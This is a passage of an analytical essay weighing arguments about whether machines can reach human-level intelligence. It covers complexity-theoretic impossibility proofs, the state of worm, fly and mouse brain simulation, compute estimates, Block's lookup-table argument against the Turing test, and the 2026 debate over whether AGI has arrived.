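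Rapaport replies that this shows at most that no *known* kind of model will work. His review includes an example of how a list of possibilities can be incomplete. Landgrebe and Smith mention three types of logic that a computer can handle, and Rapaport names three more, one of which researchers at his and Smith's university had been using in AI for some 40 years. He also points out that the experts Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems think such systems can be understood and call them algorithmic.

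Rapaport also asks why anyone needs perfect predictions. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. Rapaport thinks the important figure is the total number of serious accidents. His colleague Stuart Shapiro observed that human-level intelligence is a range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

Predicting what a system will do is also a different task from producing another system of the same kind. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in Oxford on a given afternoon next June, but his model can generate a realistic June afternoon. Similarly, a machine could hold a conversation without being able to predict what a particular person will say tomorrow, which even that person's spouse can't do.

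The argument also doesn't address Deutsch's claim. Landgrebe and Smith are mostly concerned with the equations that people can write down, while Deutsch is concerned with whether a suitable program exists. A program that tracked every atom in a brain would need the laws of physics, a complete description of the brain at one moment and an enormous computer, but no theory of complex systems. Probably nobody will ever have that description or that computer. So complexity is a good reason to expect the work to be hard, and perhaps a reason to try a method other than modelling a brain.

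### A proof about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that cognition is computation and that people could in principle recreate it in a machine. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that no learning method could produce human-like intelligence from data in a realistic amount of time. In a 2018 talk, *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, Iris van Rooij had already urged her colleagues to think about computational efficiency. She quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks it is a mistake to dismiss efficiency as a merely practical question.

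Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take 40 trillion years on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her data are flawless samples from a distribution, D, which pairs situations with the behaviours that people might show in them. She needs to find a program, A, that is short enough to fit in her computer's memory. For each situation *s*, only some of the possible behaviours B are human-like, and the paper calls these B*ₛ*. A program that picked at random would choose one of them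 with probability |B*ₛ*|/|B|. Ingenia succeeds if she has a reasonable chance of finding a program for which

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*|/|B| + ε(*n*).

Here ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are ten possible behaviours and two are human-like, guessing works 20 per cent of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. This requirement is deliberately weak, so that the result would apply all the more to real engineers with messy data.

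They then show that if Ingenia could do this quickly, she could also solve a problem that is known to be intractable:

1. In a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver gets strings of *n* noughts and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. (Like nearly all such results, this assumes that certain notoriously hard problems have no fast solution, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.)
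3. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method. She gives it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and tests the program it produces on fresh examples. She repeats this several times and keeps the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, she answers "perfect", and otherwise "chance". She will almost certainly be right, so she has a fast solution to an intractable puzzle, which is impossible.

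Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", and that anyone who finds one very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. In a later Radboud University press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij went further and said that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition, even with astronomical resources.

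### The gap in the proof

The problem is in the third step. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn *human behaviour*, but the proof uses it on arbitrary strings and labels. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could work on the first kind of data and fail on the second. It then wouldn't solve the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction. To close the gap, the proof has to let D be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. That includes labels from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to produce unpredictable output. Computer scientists have known for decades that no method can learn all such distributions. Human behaviour is much more orderly. For instance, a record of people's chess moves will mostly obey the rules of chess.

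To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", which describe what is in a large collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof now appears to show that no machine can learn to label the photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

People can make the same mistake with other hardness results. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem that Blum and Rivest published in 1992. They considered a network with only two hidden units and one output unit, and asked whether any settings would make it classify a given set of examples correctly. Even this problem is notoriously hard in the worst case. Developers nevertheless train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, because they don't meet the worst case. But the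 paper also warns that the existence of the right settings is no general reason to expect training to find them with a realistic amount of computation, and this warning applies to Graves and Deutsch.

How well a machine learns depends heavily on the preferences built into it before it sees any data, which computer scientists call its inductive bias. A convolutional network, the type that did well on ImageNet, looks for the same features everywhere in a picture. This suits photographs because a cat can appear in any part of one. Averaged over all conceivable problems, no learner does better than any other, but real learners face only some of those problems. Every child comes to behave like a human being after a few years' experience, with the help of a brain that evolved to make this possible. A proof that machines can't do the same would have to show that no machine could have a suitable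 inductive bias or acquire one in a reasonable time.

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable. He suggests that someone might repair the proof by defining "human-like" mathematically, which nobody has managed, or by finding some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. For example, people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, and some of these can't be learned from the inputs and answers alone. But they might be easy to learn from a record of the intermediate steps. If that record leaves out something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, a machine's failure to learn the algorithm is uninteresting, because a person couldn't predict the result either.

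His objection defeats the proof as it stands. The proof is also hard to apply to existing systems, because it sets such a low standard. If a situation is a typed question and the possible behaviours are all strings of letters up to some length, hardly any of those strings are sensible replies, so a chatbot that answered sensibly one time in a hundred would beat chance by an enormous margin. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations grow more complex, and that typed questions are a small part of human life. But they would then have to accept that a chatbot's success at typed questions is real, and they would need evidence from tests, rather than the theorem, to show where that success ends.

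The theorem also covers only one route, in which Ingenia has to match human behaviour using examples of it. A system that learns mathematics by attempting proofs and having a program check them has another source of information, and so does an engineer with a scan of a brain. Graves's definition doesn't require a machine to behave like a person.

### What "possible in principle" leaves open

None of these objections shows that a machine with human abilities is impossible, and Kassan conceded in 2017 that nothing intrinsic rules one out. Graves could even accept Kassan's comparison with a lift to a satellite, which would break no law of nature, and still expect somebody to build it. The two men hardly disagree about whether such a machine is possible, the question Graves opens with, and van Rooij and her colleagues agree with them. Among the critics, only Penrose has an argument that, if sound,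 would prevent an ordinary computer from matching human abilities even with unlimited time and memory.

We can know that such a machine is possible without knowing when to expect it. Graves thought the necessary breakthroughs might be 15 years away, or 50, or more. He also cited a 2013 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a median 50 per cent chance that machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2050. Someone could reject all these predictions about research without doubting that the brain is a mechanism.

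The resources needed are just as uncertain. Depending on how much of a brain's detail matters, "enough time and memory" might mean a large data centre or more matter than the universe contains. A simulation that could treat each neuron as a fairly simple unit would need far less computation than one that had to follow the neuron's molecules. The only method the argument itself provides is to copy a brain, and Graves's upper bound can't be converted into years or money until somebody finds out how much there is to copy.

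## How far simulation of real brains has got

In his 2006 article, Kassan tried to work out how much a simulation of the brain would have to copy. He began with a small case, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists had published a map of their connections in 1986, but nobody had made a computer model of the worm's nervous system. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million times as many neurons.

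Kassan then estimated how large a program to simulate the brain would be. The cortex has about a thousand trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. If the program needed one line of code for each, it would be 25 million times the size of Microsoft Windows, which had about 40 million lines and was probably the largest piece of software ever written. Big software projects often fail, so he put the chance of finishing this one at "effectively zero". He added that even at the lowest error rate on record, the program would contain 20 trillion errors.

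### A line of code for every synapse

The division is correct, but a simulation doesn't need a separate line of code for each synapse. A program that simulates a million synapses can be exactly as long as one that simulates two, because it contains a rule for how synapses behave and the computer applies that rule to every entry in a list of numbers. Programmers have to write and debug only the rule, not the list.

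Kassan anticipated this objection. He allowed that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data, but called the distinction "unimportant". Language models show that the distinction matters a great deal. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, more than 4,000 for every line of code in Windows, by Kassan's figure for its length. But those numbers were all set by training, and the code that defines such a network can fit in a few hundred lines.

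Mistakes in the data are also less serious than mistakes in code. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Both worms still function, whereas a copy of Windows with 40 per cent of its lines changed would not start.

Another of Kassan's calculations contained an error that favoured his opponents. He wrote that the cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial neural network, and assumed that a network with three layers of 64 units could have 17 million connections. He got that figure by raising 64 to the fourth power, but he should have added the connections between layers, which gives about 12,000. On his own assumption of at least 10,000 numbers per synapse, the cortex needs 10¹⁹ numbers,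 about 57 million times as many as GPT-3 has. That gap is still enormous, but much smaller than a factor of 600 billion.

Training can find a language model's parameters because any values that predict text well will do. To copy a particular brain, researchers need that brain's own values, which they have to measure or guess. Kassan's argument therefore fails as a claim about software, though the need for these measurements gives it some force.

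### The worm

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. If it produces them another way, they call it a simulation. A language model trained on somebody's diary would be a simulation. Asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

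No worm model they describe fully meets this standard, although modellers have been trying since before Kassan wrote. They simulated the worm's movement in the 1990s, and in 2005 a Japanese-led project simulated its motor control but used machine learning to fill in values that nobody had measured. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go from the neurons to the body but not back.

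BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues presented in 2024, links 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, so that the neurons move the body and its movement changes what they sense. Each neuron is divided into sections less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. The team used measured cell shapes, wiring and ion channels, the pores that carry electric current in and out of a cell. They checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by functional group. Nobody had measured the strengths of the synapses, so an optimisation program adjusted them until the neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings of real worms. The simulated worm then zigzagged towards a chemical that attracts real ones.

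This is an advance on 2006, but the model has fewer than half the worm's neurons and shows only one kind of behaviour. Its agreement with the recordings is weak evidence that its synapses are right, because the program set them to match the recordings, and different settings can produce the same overall activity.

An ordinary computer can already run a model of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm C. elegans, so a bigger one wouldn't help much. The worm is hard to simulate partly because many of its neurons use gradual changes of voltage instead of all-or-nothing pulses, and because they also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated individual neurons and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. They found that signals often didn't follow the routes that the wiring map suggested, which supports Kassan's earlier warning that "mapping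 is not the same as modeling".

### The fly

Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly, which has nearly 500 times as many neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Electron microscopes photographed the brain in very thin slices, software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the software's mistakes.

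Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a working model of more than 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage *V* drifts back towards a resting level *V*₀ while incoming signals *I* push it up or down:

τ d*V*/d*t* = *V*₀ − *V* + *I*.

Here τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse to its neighbours and resets. The size of the push to each neighbour is the number of synapses between the two cells multiplied by a constant *w*. A neuron with ten excitatory synapses onto another pushes it by 10*w*, and one with four inhibitory synapses pushes it by −4*w*. A separate prediction of which chemical each neuron releases determined whether its synapses were treated as excitatory or inhibitory.

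The modellers tuned only *w*, setting it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They assumed that neurons are silent until stimulated, and they left out electrical synapses and most of the effects of chemicals such as dopamine. They then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments on living flies.

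That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. It is stronger evidence than the worm's zigzag because most of the tests concerned facts that nobody had used to tune the model. But the tests mainly covered two well-studied circuits, one of which was used to set *w*, and the model had no body.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) gave a similar model a simulated body. They used a wiring map of another female fly's nervous system that includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs, and built a network of 172,433 neurons with Shiu's settings unchanged. Smells in a simulated arena determined how the model's odour receptors fired, and the firing of its leg motor neurons determined how the body moved. They did not train the network on any task.

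Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, searched nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind walls. They reached 95 per cent of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring so that each neuron had the same number of connections but to different neurons, the flies reached 18 per cent. Random walks at the same speed reached about 7 per cent. A replay of the successful flies' leg commands with the senses switched off reached 2 per cent, so the network was responding to its surroundings rather than producing a lucky sequence of steps.

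The comparison with shuffled wiring is good evidence that the details of the map matter. It doesn't show that the map is sufficient, because the researchers also had to connect the network to the body. Their rule for the legs turns the motor neurons' firing rates into forward steps, so the network doesn't coordinate the legs itself. The rule also steers the body using neurons known to signal whether a smell is attractive. Some of the simulated fly's ability therefore comes from the researchers' knowledge of flies.

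Tests without the body gave more mixed results. Of 15 pathways that biologists already understood, seven behaved as expected. The signal that makes a fly jump away from danger stopped one step short of the jump muscle until the researchers added a connection to represent an electrical synapse missing from the map. Any smell activated about 68 per cent of a group of memory cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in real flies. To make the model learn to avoid a particular smell, the researchers had to weaken one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength.

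The value of *w* also worked poorly when carried over from one map to the other, so the constant has to be readjusted by hand, which a real fly doesn't need in order to eat. In Shiu's model, sugar neurons firing 100 times a second strongly activated the mouthpart neuron. In the new model, the same rate produced no response, and even when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, the mouthpart neuron fired only about twice a second.

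Earlier in the year, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) also used the fly's wiring to control a simulated body, but in a network trained on the task. Training makes good movement easier to achieve, but it can make up for whatever the wiring leaves out, so it is harder to tell how much the wiring contributes. Minnick and colleagues' untrained network is a better test of the wiring, but their work is a recent preprint that other laboratories have yet to check.

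### A cubic millimetre of mouse

No comparable model of a mammal exists, because nobody has a complete map of a mammal's brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of its brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of neurons in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the map especially useful for studying how wiring relates to function. But people have fully checked only about 2 per cent of the neurons, and a piece of visual cortex doesn't produce a mouse's behaviour by itself.

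Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network then predicted how the neurons would respond to new films. It did not use the neurons' wiring, so it is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. The older Blue Brain Project instead modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in detail, but had to infer most of the wiring from the cells' shapes and positions.

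Kassan said in 2006 that joining three million cockroach brains together wouldn't produce a human one. He was right that success with an insect doesn't automatically scale up. But a method for inferring how a neuron behaves from its appearance might, if researchers can develop one in small animals, where they can check the answers. They will also need cheaper maps. One estimate puts the cost of correcting a map of a whole mouse brain by hand at more than a billion dollars, though a new AI system reportedly speeds up the work 84-fold. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away.

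### How much computing power a brain needs

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does. One of his methods counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it has to do 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

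After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10 per cent.

Present hardware covers most of that range. The supercomputer El Capitan does more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 1,500 times Carlsmith's middle figure. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a cluster of 100,000 chips at Elon Musk's company xAI, which could in theory do 10²⁰ lower-precision operations a second. That is 10¹⁵ per chip, so a single chip may in theory already match Carlsmith's middle figure for a brain. Reaching the top of the range would take ten such clusters.

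Copying a brain could take far more computing power than matching its abilities. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that it would take 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters. The simple neurons in the fly models need 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. Neurons with realistic ion channels can need more than a thousand, and a simulation of individual atoms usually covers less than a few millionths of a second of a cell's life. Emulation at 10³⁰ operations a second would need ten billion clusters like xAI's.

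Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain vary widely, even for a fixed level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues' full text gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second for a mouse brain, while their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives 50 to 100 times as much. The web summary estimates that a human brain would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory, and it lists memory and the speed of connections between processors as the main hardware problems. In 2006 Kassan complained that even with unlimited computing power "we wouldn't know what to do with it," which is still largely true of copying a human brain.

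### Aeroplanes and birds

In the Scientific American blog post *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, John Horgan made a similar complaint. He compared brain simulations to the "planes" that some Melanesian islanders built from palm fronds and coconut shells after the Second World War. He thought modellers had copied the parts of the brain they could see without knowing which ones made it function.

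Supporters of AI often counter that engineers built aeroplanes without feathers or flapping wings, so perhaps they can build intelligence without copying neurons. If so, the slow progress in simulating the brains of worms and flies is little evidence of when machines will become intelligent.

Kassan answered the analogy with flight in 2006 by comparing aviation's record with AI's. Within 50 years of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, there were airlines, helicopters and jets, and a pilot had broken the sound barrier. After more than 50 years of research, he wrote, AI had "nothing but promises and failures". But he counted aviation's 50 years from its first success and AI's from the start of research. The English engineer George Cayley had sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a tail in 1799, and a sceptic who gave aviation 50 years from then would have given up in 1849, 54 years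 before the Wrights flew. Kassan's comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the analogy guarantees quick success, but it doesn't show that machines must copy brains.

The analogy works for flight because people can recognise flying without looking at how it is done, and because the same physics applies to birds and aircraft. The lift on a wing is

*L* = ½ρ*v*²*SC*,

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the area of the wing and *C* a number that depends on its shape and angle. Doubling the speed gives four times the lift, for a gliding gull or an airliner. The equation doesn't mention feathers, so engineers can tell that feathers are optional.

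Nobody has an equation like this for intelligence. With one, researchers could say which features of the brain matter to solving problems and which only keep it alive. They could still succeed without one, as the Wrights flew before anyone had a mature theory of lift. The Wrights measured the lift of small wings in a wind tunnel and kept the shapes that worked. They also learned from birds, which twist their wings to keep their balance. AI researchers could likewise borrow some ideas from the brain and find the rest by experiment.

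The analogy also depends on what people want from the machine. An aeroplane flies, but it can't land on a twig, heal a broken wing or lay an egg. Similarly, a machine that solved every problem might lack other things brains have, perhaps including felt experience.

Even for problem-solving, success is harder to recognise than flight. Anyone who doubts that a model aeroplane hanging from a ceiling is flying can cut the string. For a similar test of a machine's intelligence, researchers would have to remove the help it gets from its builders and from the people who wrote its training text, but they don't agree on how much of that help is outside support and how much is part of the machine's own ability.

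## Whether behaviour is enough to show intelligence

Alan Turing's test judges a machine by its answers, regardless of where its ability comes from. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages on any subject with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the person. If judges do no better than chance, the machine passes. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, then gives an answer that is 100 too low. Instant, correct answers every time would show the judge which respondent was the machine.

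McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Turing offered his test only as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so he didn't think a machine had to pass it to be intelligent. On the radio in 1952, Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether it could think, but was "near enough for our present purposes".

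The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), worried that the result of a Turing test would depend too much on the judge. A sharp judge might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical, and a gullible one might accept a machine with no intelligence. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

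### Block's lookup table

Block therefore removed the judge. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a sensible reply, and he considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. (He chose the word "capacity" so that the definition would still cover people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.) He then described a machine that fits the definition:

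1. Two people can type only a limited number of different conversations in an hour, because there are only so many words and nobody types infinitely fast.
2. A vast team of programmers records every such conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. They might decide what is sensible by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a remark, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second line, B.
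4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth line. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

The machine would reply sensibly to everything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the programmer who thought of it would deserve the credit. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

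Block accepts that minds unlike ours can be intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to process information quite differently. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing the behaviour, such as looking up every reply.

McDermott rejects the argument, though he says almost everyone who hears it accepts it. He supposes that cognitive science might one day produce a working computer model of a mind. A program could then convert the model into a table automatically, much as software can make another program run faster, and no programmer would have to invent the replies. McDermott thinks we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the model. But the conversion replaces all the model's internal steps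 with a search through a list, so someone who thinks the mind depends on how its parts affect one another has a good reason to treat the two differently.

Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. That behaviour has at least one gap, since a table finished last year contains nothing about this morning's news. Block answers that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent.

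### How large the table would be

Consider a conversation of just 200 words, which takes little more than a minute to speak, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10⁴ choices for each word, so the number of possible sequences is

(10⁴)²⁰⁰ = 10⁸⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole sequence, the list would fill 10⁷²⁰ universes.

Most of these sequences are gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10²⁰⁰ sequences. A smaller table would list only what the judge might type, with one reply to each possibility, but if the judge types 100 of the 200 words, it would still need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Block mentions Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words, which would reduce the original figure to about 10⁵⁸⁶. His own rough estimate for a full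 hour was 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is right that if intelligence *means* the capacity to converse sensibly, a single conceivable machine that does so without intelligence refutes the definition, even if no universe like ours could contain it. But a test can be useful without being a definition, just as footprints in fresh snow are good evidence that someone has walked past, although the wind could conceivably have carved them. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world.

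In practice, then, anything that can converse sensibly on any subject a judge picks has to work out most of its replies, but it might do so with little intelligence. Block suggests that a relatively small set of recorded conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored in long tests, misread questions and ramble. This worry is more realistic than the giant table, and the calculation doesn't address it.

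### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the machines Turing envisioned now exist. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, appeared in Nature in February with the subtitle "The evidence is clear". Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning and Leon Bergen is a linguist.

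They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They break this into breadth, meaning abilities in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They judge how much of each is enough from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports that they also list what general intelligence doesn't require. A machine needn't know everything or be able to do every task, since no human does or can, and it needn't work as a brain does or outperform people.

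Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, in which someone accepts the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis. It goes roughly as follows:

1. We judge that other people are intelligent from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
2. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates until intelligence is the best explanation.
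3. Current language models provide evidence of the same kinds, and more of it than we usually ask of a person.
4. Unless we are biased in favour of humans, we should draw the same conclusion about the models.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence by difficulty. At what they call the Turing-test level, a system needs basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it needs gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They say current models meet both standards. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people have made.

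In March 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported a test in which judges talked for five minutes with a real person and the language model GPT-4.5, then decided which was human. The judges chose the model 73 per cent of the time. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have chosen it 50 per cent of the time.

This clearly counts as passing, but it is weak evidence of intelligence. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of person, so its score partly reflects how well they wrote the part. In the same experiment, ELIZA fooled judges 23 per cent of the time. Five minutes of small talk also doesn't test much of what people mean by general intelligence. The expert-level evidence is better, because the correctness of a solution to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on a judge's impression.

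### Their answers to objections

Chen and colleagues discuss the complaint that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail at truly new problems. Alfredo Vannacci rejects Chen and colleagues' conclusion, but in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* he summarises the evidence against the complaint: models solve new mathematical problems, write working code, pass professional exams and transfer skills between distant fields. If models really do these things, the prediction that they must fail is false. They could still be recombining patterns, since much human problem-solving consists of combining known methods.

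One reply to the objection that AI models lack a model of the world is that having one requires only "the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". Someone who knows how a kitchen works, for example, can say what would have happened if nobody had turned off the gas. This standard is too low, because Block's lookup table of stored replies also contains sensible answers to questions about the gas, and would therefore have a world model. A world model in the usual sense is something inside a system that it uses to work out such answers, so good answers are only evidence of one.

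On whether intelligence needs a body, they point out that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it communicated by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that Hawking was still an embodied human being. Hawking's case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of nearly all movement, but he had already spent years learning about the world by moving around in it. The alien is a better example, but it shows only that people would call such a being intelligent. A critic may think they would be assuming it had once learned from a world of its own.

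They compare a language model, which responds only when asked a question, to the Oracle of Delphi, which also spoke only when consulted. They say that inventing facts doesn't rule out intelligence, because people have false memories and often assert them confidently. That is true, but another commenter on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky. A model that can't do this lacks a useful ability, although a person who lacked it would still be intelligent.

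### What the critics object to

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Edward Feser objects to defining intelligence by the ability to perform "cognitive" tasks. He says the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also says it is too broad to exclude mimicry, and compares it to defining gold as a yellowish metal and then declaring a lump of pyrite to be gold. He thinks that mathematics and language result from intelligence, but that its essence has to do with forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

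Colour is a poor test for gold, but other tests of how the metal behaves are much better. Gold flattens when hit with a hammer, while pyrite shatters, and people reliably told the two apart this way long before anyone knew about atomic structure. So even if the definition in Nature is loose, a varied set of hard tests might distinguish intelligence from imitation. However, AI researchers, unlike prospectors, have no supply of undisputed fakes on which to try the tests.

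Feser also denies that there is anything to explain by inference. Like Kassan, he compares AI to stage magic, and says we know that Penn and Teller are only simulating magic because we know what kind of methods they use. He thinks a computer's methods show just as surely that it only simulates intelligence because, as Searle argued, programs respond only to the form of symbols. That argument has the same difficulties here as in the Chinese room, and if it succeeds, no test result could matter. But Feser also says that models can often be "tripped up" in ways that reveal a lack of understanding, and that fixing those mistakes only makes the simulation more convincing. He can't fairly count failures as evidence against understanding if he won't count successes as evidence for it.

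Nature also published critical letters. In one of them, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) says that Chen and colleagues treat a person and a language model as two black boxes judged by their outputs, although only the person is one. He argues that nobody fully understands how a human mind produces behaviour, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", which he thinks explains what the models do without any need for understanding. He doesn't claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but says that to establish it, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

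If that standard is taken literally, no computer could meet it, however intelligent, because its circuits fully account for everything it does. Brains might not meet it either. A full account of a system's parts doesn't show that the whole can't think, just as explaining the cash register's gears doesn't show that it can't calculate. Token prediction is also the goal of training, not the method a network learns for meeting it, and Bergen admits that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci would have a strong case if he required only evidence that a model solves problems by some method that deserves to be called reasoning.

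In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their letter in Nature, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for artificial general intelligence. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high scores on standard tests don't establish this, especially when developers train models on material that closely resembles the tests. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) questions whether there is a single standard. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, and so answers the question posed in Nature with yes in one sense and no in another.

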